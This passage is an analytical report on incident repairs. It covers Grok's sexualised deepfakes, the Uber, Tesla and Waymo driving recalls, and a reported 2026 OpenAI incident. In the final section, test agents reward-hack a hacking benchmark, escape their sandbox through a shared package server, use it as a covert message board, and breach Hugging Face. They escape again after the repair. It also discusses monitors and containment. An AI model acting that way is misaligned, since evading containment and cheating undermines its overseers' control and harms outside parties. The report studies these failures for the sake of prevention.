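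X initially held users responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a warning from X's safety account that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Musk said that Grok refuses illegal requests and obeys each country's laws, that "adversarial hacking" sometimes produces something unexpected, and that the company then fixes the bug immediately (reproduced by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2026).

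That explanation fits the incident poorly. Users needed only a photograph and a plain request, and they got sexualised images in enormous numbers. The fix was not immediate either. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited the feature to paying subscribers, so fewer people could use it, but it could still produce the same images. NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* carried a statement from Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, who called it an insult that Grok would still do this for anyone willing to pay.

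On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, X blocked the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing and added country-specific blocks. Taylor Wessing noted that the limits reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the separate Grok assistant within X. It also noted that people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear the next morning. Free Malaysia Today's *California demands Elon Musk's xAI stop producing sexual deepfake content* (2026) reported that Reuters tested Grok on 16 January and found that it still made sexualised images in private.

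Reuters also found that Grok produced such images even when testers told it the subjects had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentioned this result in October without dating the test, so the report does not establish how Grok behaved by then.

### What xAI could have known by 29 December

Apps that undress people in photographs had been popular since 2017, and Euronews (2026) cites a 118% increase in 2024. Earlier in December 2025, the British government had announced plans to outlaw such tools. According to Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*, the head of the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child abuse imagery, said the tools had "no reason to exist as a product", and the Children's Commissioner for England had called for a complete ban. These warnings described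 what Grok's new feature could do, although none of them named Grok.

In Britain it was already illegal to share an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-generated one, and to possess artificial sexual images of children. Geo News reported that creating a deepfake of an adult was also already a crime, but Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, dates that offence to 6 February 2026. California's deepfake pornography law, AB 621, had been in force for about two weeks when the state's attorney general invoked it, according to CalMatters' *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026).

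The hazard was therefore public knowledge, and a standard assessment would probably have found it too. The law helps define what counted as standard. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making any significant change (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for new functions that critically affect a very large platform's risks.

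Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the EU law mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that the reports should have covered it in either case, though X may have considered it a separate service.

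It is less clear how far xAI had fallen behind its competitors. Vergnolle cites a lawsuit claiming that the company lacked "industry-standard guardrails", but this is an allegation rather than a comparison of tools. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

xAI certainly knew that its models could produce explicit material, because it advertised a "spicy mode" that did so. In California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, Rob Bonta blamed that mode for the spread of images made without consent. But a company can decide to offer adult content and still block edits of real people, so the advertising does not establish that anyone at xAI expected this use.

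### Counting the images

Three groups estimated the scale. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reported that AI Forensics, a research group, worked from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. The New York Times (2026) made an estimate it considered conservative. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million Grok had posted.

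| Estimate by | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% of images |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |

The percentages differ partly because they are based on different definitions, and none of them measures the number of victims. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not examined prompts or original photographs, or determined whether the people shown had consented. Its total may therefore include invented people and people who consented, such as Musk, who appeared in a bikini.

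CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is based on about 100 images in its sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the classifier's mistakes about age would add to that uncertainty. Vergnolle describes the number as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but it is a central estimate of sexualised images, not a minimum or a legal finding. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images, according to News' *California orders Musks xAI to stop sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Both he and CCDH could be right, since a picture can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

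X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, and others could still be opened at their direct URLs after X had removed the posts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### Regulators and courts

Malaysia and Indonesia responded fastest, by blocking Grok. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, partly to determine whether X had assessed Grok's functions before deploying them (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026).

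Neither had produced a finding by late 2026. In October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content. It dropped the part about protecting children from pornography, without a finding, after X closed a gap in its age checks, as Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records. Vergnolle described the Commission's case as still running on 3 December. (The €120 million that the Commission fined X in December 2025 was for other breaches, such as misleading verification badges.)

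A gap in British law also kept Ofcom from investigating illegal images made in the standalone Grok app. Ofcom explained in February that the Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if users can share them with each other, the chatbot finds them through a web search, or they are pornographic. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, has wider scope here and opened investigations of both X and xAI, covering the safeguards in Grok's design.

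In California, Bonta gave xAI five days from 16 January to confirm what it was doing. CalMatters reported that he welcomed the restrictions but considered their impact unclear. Focal News' *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's xAI and X Over Grok's Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the two states sued Musk's companies on 23 November for penalties and court orders, accusing them of stripping safeguards from Grok.

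Musk's main objection is that Britain wants to suppress free speech, as PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reported. This objection has some merit for swimwear pictures of adults, which are lawful in some places, but none for sexual images of children. It is also irrelevant to whether X assessed the feature before releasing it.

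### The EU ban of December 2026

The broadest response came from legislators. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reported that the provisional agreement in May covered systems built for that purpose and systems sold "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent it. General image tools like Grok fall into the second category. Developers must now consider this hazard before selling in the EU, even if no incident has happened. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft.

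On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their regulators, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new prohibition when it could have enforced the risk assessments it already required. Her objection is a good one for X, but the ban also covers developers that do not run a large platform, which those assessments miss.

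### How far each repair reached

The clearest recurrence was in January, when the same hazard remained after xAI added a paywall and again after it blocked the feature on one account. The May and July incidents are a weaker example. In both, altered instructions reached a public account before anyone stopped them, but the May change was a person's unauthorised edit and the July change was a faulty update. The January photographs involved a different hazard, so they are little evidence of whether the July fix worked. xAI may well have fixed the faults behind the political replies.

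Checking how Grok would behave after each change to its prompt, code or features might have caught all three failures. The code review checks from May might have partly done this, but xAI did not say what they involved. It published its prompts but no internal assessment of the changes that went wrong, so outsiders cannot tell whether nobody looked for the hazard in the photo feature or somebody found it and xAI released the feature anyway. The first is plausible given xAI's tiny safety team, and the second is possible given that the company sells "spicy" content. More safety staff would help with the first problem but would do little about the second unless they could stop a release. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the Commission ordered X to keep Grok documents until the end of 2026, and those documents may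 show which happened.

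## Automated driving: repairs at Uber, Tesla and Waymo tested by regulators

Outsiders could judge Grok's repairs only by watching how the bot behaved afterwards. Driving software gets closer scrutiny because American investigators can demand a company's records, reconstruct a crash second by second, and test the repaired car themselves.

### How a recall works when the remedy is software

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, or NHTSA persuades it that there is one, the manufacturer files a recall report describing the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy. For faulty software the remedy is usually a wireless update, so a recalled car may not need to go to a workshop. If problems continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate, and may then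 demand a new or wider recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates particular accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot require them.

A company can repair software before or after filing a recall. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, finished one repair in November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It was still developing the remedy for another problem, robotaxis driving into standing water, when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged that recall filing. Waymo had already restricted driving in bad weather as an interim measure, and NHTSA required an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

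Updates after a recall can also change a software remedy. Waymo favours further discussion of how recall procedures should treat software that keeps changing, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

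The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away at 43 mph and had ample room to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, and it did not account for a pedestrian crossing there, Smart Cities Dive reported. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It still did not brake, because Uber had not enabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, according to preliminary findings quoted by Streetsblog USA (2018). The operator, who had been looking at her phone during the trip, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

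The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate way to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It attributed all three to Uber's poor safety culture.

These conclusions came after the crash, but they concern choices made before it. Uber knew that its system would not brake in an emergency, and everyone knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks. A basic hazard assessment could have shown that if the software failed to recognise a pedestrian, the operator would have to stop the car, and that nothing would stop it if the operator wasn't watching. Uber's cars in Tempe had also crashed before, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving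 Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward*.

Uber took its test cars off public roads after the crash. When it resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on. The braking was a strong corrective action because it works whether or not anyone is paying attention. A second operator is a weaker one, though two operators can keep each other off their phones. Uber agreed to sell the unit two years later, so its later record provides little evidence of how well the repairs would have held up.

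After finishing its report, the NTSB wrote to NHTSA that anyone testing automated vehicles on public roads needed to be subject to safety risk management requirements. Arizona had no such requirements. IEEE Spectrum reported that the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles had met only twice, and that officials had collected no information from companies to monitor their safety.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

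Tesla sold the public a system with a similar weakness. Autopilot controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver must supervise constantly and take over when necessary. By November 2019, four years before Tesla's recall, the NTSB had published its report on the Tempe crash, which described what can happen when a person in that role stops paying attention.

The recall followed a two-year NHTSA investigation of roughly 1,000 crashes in which drivers had been using Autopilot. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reported NHTSA's conclusion that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security and was easy to misuse. Tesla disagreed with the findings but agreed to add warnings and alerts, according to Electrek (2024). But in its recall filing of 12 December 2023, Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might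 not be enough to prevent misuse.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy.

| Problem | Tesla's change | What makes it work |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that part of Autopilot has switched off | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever and cancels all of it if the driver steers by accident | The owner has to turn the setting on |
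| Drivers use Autopilot off highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | The driver has to respond |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments | The driver has to respond |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot | The car enforces it, but only after repeated lapses |
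| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y | The driver has to read it |

Most of Tesla's remedy falls near the weak end of the hospital ranking because it largely consists of asking drivers to pay attention. The suspension is stronger because a driver cannot simply ignore it. Preventing Autopilot from starting on unsuitable roads would have been stronger still, but Fortune (2024) noted that the remedy for those roads was more warnings.

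In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query the same day. By then Tesla had reported 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine of them the car had hit something or someone in its path, in six it had lost control on a slippery surface, and in five the driver had accidentally overridden the steering. The original investigation had included all three types of crash.

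NHTSA also tested the update at its own research centre. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Fortune reported this result without mentioning that the camera was covered, which makes the finding sound broader than it was. The warnings may have improved when the camera could see the driver, but a driver can cover the camera, so the result still shows a weakness.

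NHTSA had other doubts. Drivers could switch the one-pull setting on or off while driving. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks since the recall. It had also released separate updates to reduce skidding crashes and collisions in turn lanes, and NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall.

The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the hazard, but not whether it reduced it. That depends on how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot and how often similar cars crashed before. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. This would allow a comparison of both groups in the same weeks. Comparing the first months after the update with the autumn before would be less reliable, since the update went out in December and winter roads cause more skids. (Owners who update late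 may also drive differently, so even the better comparison isn't perfect.)

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is excellent coverage for a recall, but it does not show whether the remedy works, and it is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion on that.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

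All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around such a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation in October. It noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had probably happened already.

Waymo explained the problem to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a robotaxi waiting for a school bus could classify itself as being in the way and drive on.

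Waymo's engineers identified this fault in October while analysing an increase in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix before the next regular update, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 2 December Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

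The fix was a strong corrective action because it removed the cause from every car. But Waymo's cars had probably passed stopped buses before the August release, since an "increase" in October implies that some such events had happened earlier. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) also reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 onward. If any of these happened before the August release, that release cannot have caused them all, and undoing its effects would not prevent all such violations.

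The hazard was foreseeable whatever its cause, because stopping for school buses is a basic legal duty. A standard assessment would check that a car does this before the release of software that changes how it responds to other vehicles. Waymo may have run such tests and missed this combination of circumstances. A photograph published with Ekbatani (2026), *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, shows the company testing its software with Austin school buses in December 2025, after the fix.

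### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district kept counting violations with the cameras on its buses, and by 20 November it had recorded 19 by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Its lawyer complained that five of these happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates, as Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. The violations recorded after 20 November are better evidence. The district had counted its 20th by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and Ekbatani reported 24 by the middle of January.

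One of them, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

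The car stopped correctly, then acted on a remote assistant's mistake. Waymo had corrected one way its cars could pass a bus, but they could still do so after a wrong answer from remote assistance. This counts as a recurrence because the hazard to the children was the same. The company could program its cars to stay put whenever they see an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. That would prevent this mistake, but a car that misread another object as a stop arm might then block the road until someone came to move it.

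### How small counts can mislead

The Austin figures show how hard it is to judge a remedy from a few incidents. Waymo's cars had averaged 1.5 violations a week before the fix, the district said, according to Asianet Newsable's *After NHTSA, US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Behavior Around School*. Between the end of the rollout on 17 November and the middle of January, the total number of violations rose from 19 to 24. These five violations may all have happened after the fix was complete.

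That period lasted about eight weeks. At the old rate, the district would have expected 12 violations, so five looks like a fall of more than half. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, the chance of seeing five or fewer when the average is 12 is about 2%. By this calculation, the fix almost certainly helped.

But school buses don't run during the holidays, and excluding Thanksgiving week and two weeks at Christmas leaves about five school weeks. At the old rate, there would have been 7.5 violations in that time, so five is only a third fewer. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would have been a 24% chance of a count that low. That chance is 13% if the count was four and 38% if it was six. The sources disagree by about one violation, since Blad reported a total of 23 later in January.

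The effect of the fix also depends on mileage. If Waymo's cars drove 50% more miles per week in Austin after the fix than before it, a drop from 1.5 violations a week to one would be a 56% drop per mile. The fix may therefore have worked rather well or hardly at all, and two months of data from one city are not enough to tell which.

### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA, which has data from more than one city, replaced its original investigation on 6 November 2026 with a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential and has not found that the fix failed.

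A majority of incidents after the fix is not necessarily alarming, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by about a third.

Waymo's defence makes this reassuring interpretation less likely. The company says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If incidents stopped when citations did, the incidents after the fix must have occurred mostly between mid-November and March, a period of 12 to 15 school weeks that is about as long as the part of the school year before the fix. In that case, the number of incidents did not fall at first, and later changes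 may have done more to reduce incidents than the recall remedy.

There are other explanations. The query covers slightly fewer cars than the recall did, but they may have driven more miles. After October 2025, school districts were watching for Waymo cars and NHTSA was asking the company for records, so a larger share of incidents may have become known. Some incidents may also have happened since March without leading to a citation. NHTSA could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing monthly counts of incidents and of the times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus.

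The NTSB began a separate investigation in January 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put its conclusions in early 2027.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo argues that its cars are still safer than human drivers, telling CBS News that they have a fifth as many injury crashes and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are the company's own figures, and they depend on which drivers and roads it uses for comparison. Even if they are right, they measure overall safety, and a car with an excellent overall record can still handle one situation badly.

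The company has also said that its cars do better than people around school buses. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, noted that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Over 36 school weeks, that is about 280 a week, against roughly one a week by Waymo's cars after the fix. But Waymo's cars did better per encounter only if human drivers as a group met stopped buses fewer than 280 times as often as the robotaxis did. Private cars in Austin probably outnumber robotaxis by more than 280 to one, but a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road, so the comparison could go either way. Peña's figure of thousands of school bus encounters a week can't resolve this because it covers the whole country.

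The 12 January incident gives Waymo's argument some support. Five vehicles besides the robotaxi passed that bus, and the NTSB describes them as passenger vehicles without identifying any as automated. But the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop, and it only had to stay stopped to avoid passing the bus.

Waymo made a similar comparison after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas its model, which it described as peer-reviewed, predicted that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But the model predicts what an attentive person would have done in the same situation, and a careful driver might have approached more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether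 the car should have been more cautious in the first place, given the school and the children nearby.

### Keeping cars off the road during repairs

In November 2025, the Austin district asked for a simpler safeguard, that Waymo stop operating while students were getting on and off buses until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In an email to Waymo, NHTSA asked whether the company had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, according to the district. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its update was sufficient and had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

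During a pause, Waymo would have lost some of its busiest hours and inconvenienced its passengers. If its cars were safer than human drivers, replacing those trips with human-driven ones might have caused more crashes. But a pause would have protected the children at bus stops from any fault in Waymo's cars, including faults nobody had yet identified. It would also have prevented the violation of 12 January, which happened at about 7:55 a.m.

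When its cars had trouble with construction zones in 2026, Waymo instead restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). That repair may also have failed. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) reported that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after its cars entered closed sections, but this single report from an Albanian outlet needs confirmation.

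## OpenAI: the Hugging Face breach, the repairs and the September escape

Waymo kept its cars running while it worked on the school bus problem, and OpenAI similarly continued testing its models in July 2026 after they took control of an internal server. Staff discovered the takeover on 5 July, rebuilt the server, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Four days later, the models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

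### Cheating on a hacking test

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran the models as agents, so each copy could issue commands and work on its task for a long time without human direction. Two models took part in the breach: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI never intended to release.

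Each agent worked in a sandbox without a direct internet connection, but the sandboxes shared an internal server that could go online to fetch software packages for them. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that it had also switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the ExploitGym test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so agents were roughly 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might store them.

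Most of the agents already had the flag, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report. But they had read about the test online and concluded that a flag would not count unless they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) did not name.

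### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report includes a detailed chronology, from which the intervals below follow.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop | 14 before |
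| 5 July | Responders find that agents have administrator control of the package server, and take it offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet | 3 before |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | 5 after |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 8 after |
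| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly | 10 after |

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. Its responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and the public learned of the incident two days later. Most of the delay came before the alert. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, apparently without suspecting that its own agents were the attackers.

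Only some of the early events count as warnings. Agents wrote their first stray file to the package server on 20 April, and on 12 May one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. But OpenAI seems to have pieced these events together after the breach, and nothing it has published suggests anyone noticed them at the time. The sighting in late May does count as a warning because staff saw the behaviour as it happened, although OpenAI dates it only to "around the same time" as 26 May.

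The alert of 27 June is the strongest evidence that the hazard was foreseeable. The on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. They knew that the sandbox was not isolating the agents, and they let the test continue. Such knowledge inside the company is the clearest grade of foreseeability, although there is no sign that anyone expected the agents to attack a third party.

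The underlying behaviour was also familiar to OpenAI. Its account of the breach refers to its work a decade earlier, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing the course. Another warning concerned persistence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that pre-release tests had missed in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI had suspended internal access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The work it described would have been hard to fit into the nine days since the breach began, so OpenAI had probably seen at least some of these failures beforehand.

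### A repair that lasted less than two days

OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July was competent but incomplete. OpenAI took the compromised server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to gain control and restricted the requests they could make. It also told the server software's maker about the flaw. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it at 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours later. The hacking tests had restarted only on 7 July, so the repair withstood them for about a day at most.

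OpenAI had fixed particular flaws in the server, but the server still connected the sandboxes to the internet, so agents that were good at finding flaws only needed to find another one to escape.

The model itself had also changed. OpenAI trained the research model during May and June, while the message board and the internet route existed. A model can learn to cheat if the scoring system doesn't detect it, just as ChatGPT had learned to flatter. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, had also risen sharply. OpenAI thinks this training probably made it easier for agents to think of a message board during the test.

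If so, stopping the training run after the May warning, which OpenAI missed, would have let the company close the route before the model learned to look for one. By July, when a new server was in use, the agents had weeks of practice at looking for such routes.

OpenAI's models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read this reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in most internal coding work. It did not run them on the hacking tests, though they were its best means of noticing the problem. OpenAI had a good reason to disable the filters that block hacking, since they would have blocked the ability it wanted to measure. That reason did not apply to the monitors, which only read the reasoning and do not lower a model's score.

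OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Sharing between agents would weaken this protection. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 1,000 agents would try to break out under test conditions. With the product's instructions and software, about five would still try, and if one succeeded and posted its method on a message board, that could help all the others.

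### Why the warnings did not travel upward

Demands for an explanation began in July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency", as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences.

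The technical report explained much of the agents' behaviour but raised a harder question about OpenAI's staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the sighting in May and the decision in June. People at OpenAI had twice seen agents get past the sandbox before the compromise of 5 July, yet the leaders who handled that compromise either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance.

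OpenAI has only partly explained this. It conceded that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident, and it was still reviewing those practices. It accepted different degrees of blame in two accounts published on the same day, writing in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and in the shorter account that they "should have".

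One reason OpenAI gave is that the behaviour did not fit its categories. A security team looks for intruders, while an alignment team studies whether models pursue the goals they are given. An agent that breaks into a server to cheat on a test concerns both, so each team may have seen only part of the problem. The security team rebuilt the server on 5 July much as it might have after an outside attack, and did not act as if the model would try again.

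The alert may also have looked harmless because it came during a hacking test, when an engineer may well take a report of network scanning as a sign that the test is working. This is a guess, but it would explain the advice of 27 June without anyone having been careless. It is also possible that senior people knew enough to stop the tests but wanted the results. Nothing OpenAI has published supports this, but OpenAI is almost the only source on what its staff knew, and only its internal messages could settle the question.

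### The plan of August 2026

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused research-cluster work that let its most advanced models execute code. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold.

OpenAI's plan for lasting changes followed on 26 August and covered containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The table uses the hospital categories to rank the plan's main actions from strong to weak, and separates what OpenAI had done from what it had promised.

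| Action | Head | State on 26 August | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the package server from research sandboxes | Containment | Done | Strong: the route no longer exists |
| Block internet access for high-risk work, including indirect routes through other systems | Containment | In force for high-risk work; wider restrictions still under way | Strong, if the block is complete |
| Run high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers | Containment | In force | Strong: one failure is not enough to escape |
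| Stop a test automatically if nobody answers an alert | Monitoring | Promised | Strong, if it works |
| Train models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken | Alignment | Partly under way | Middling: makes cheating rarer |
| Monitor the reasoning of advanced models and page staff | Monitoring | In force for training and tests with tools; wider coverage promised | Middling: detects an escape but does not prevent it |
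| Pause a run if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Monitoring and incident response | In force | Weak: relies on staff to comply |
| Define which warnings staff must escalate, and who can stop a run | Incident response | Promised | Weak: relies on staff to comply |

OpenAI listed most of these items under the heading "Changes made", but it described several of them, including the tools for shutting down tests quickly, as things it "is developing" or "will" do.

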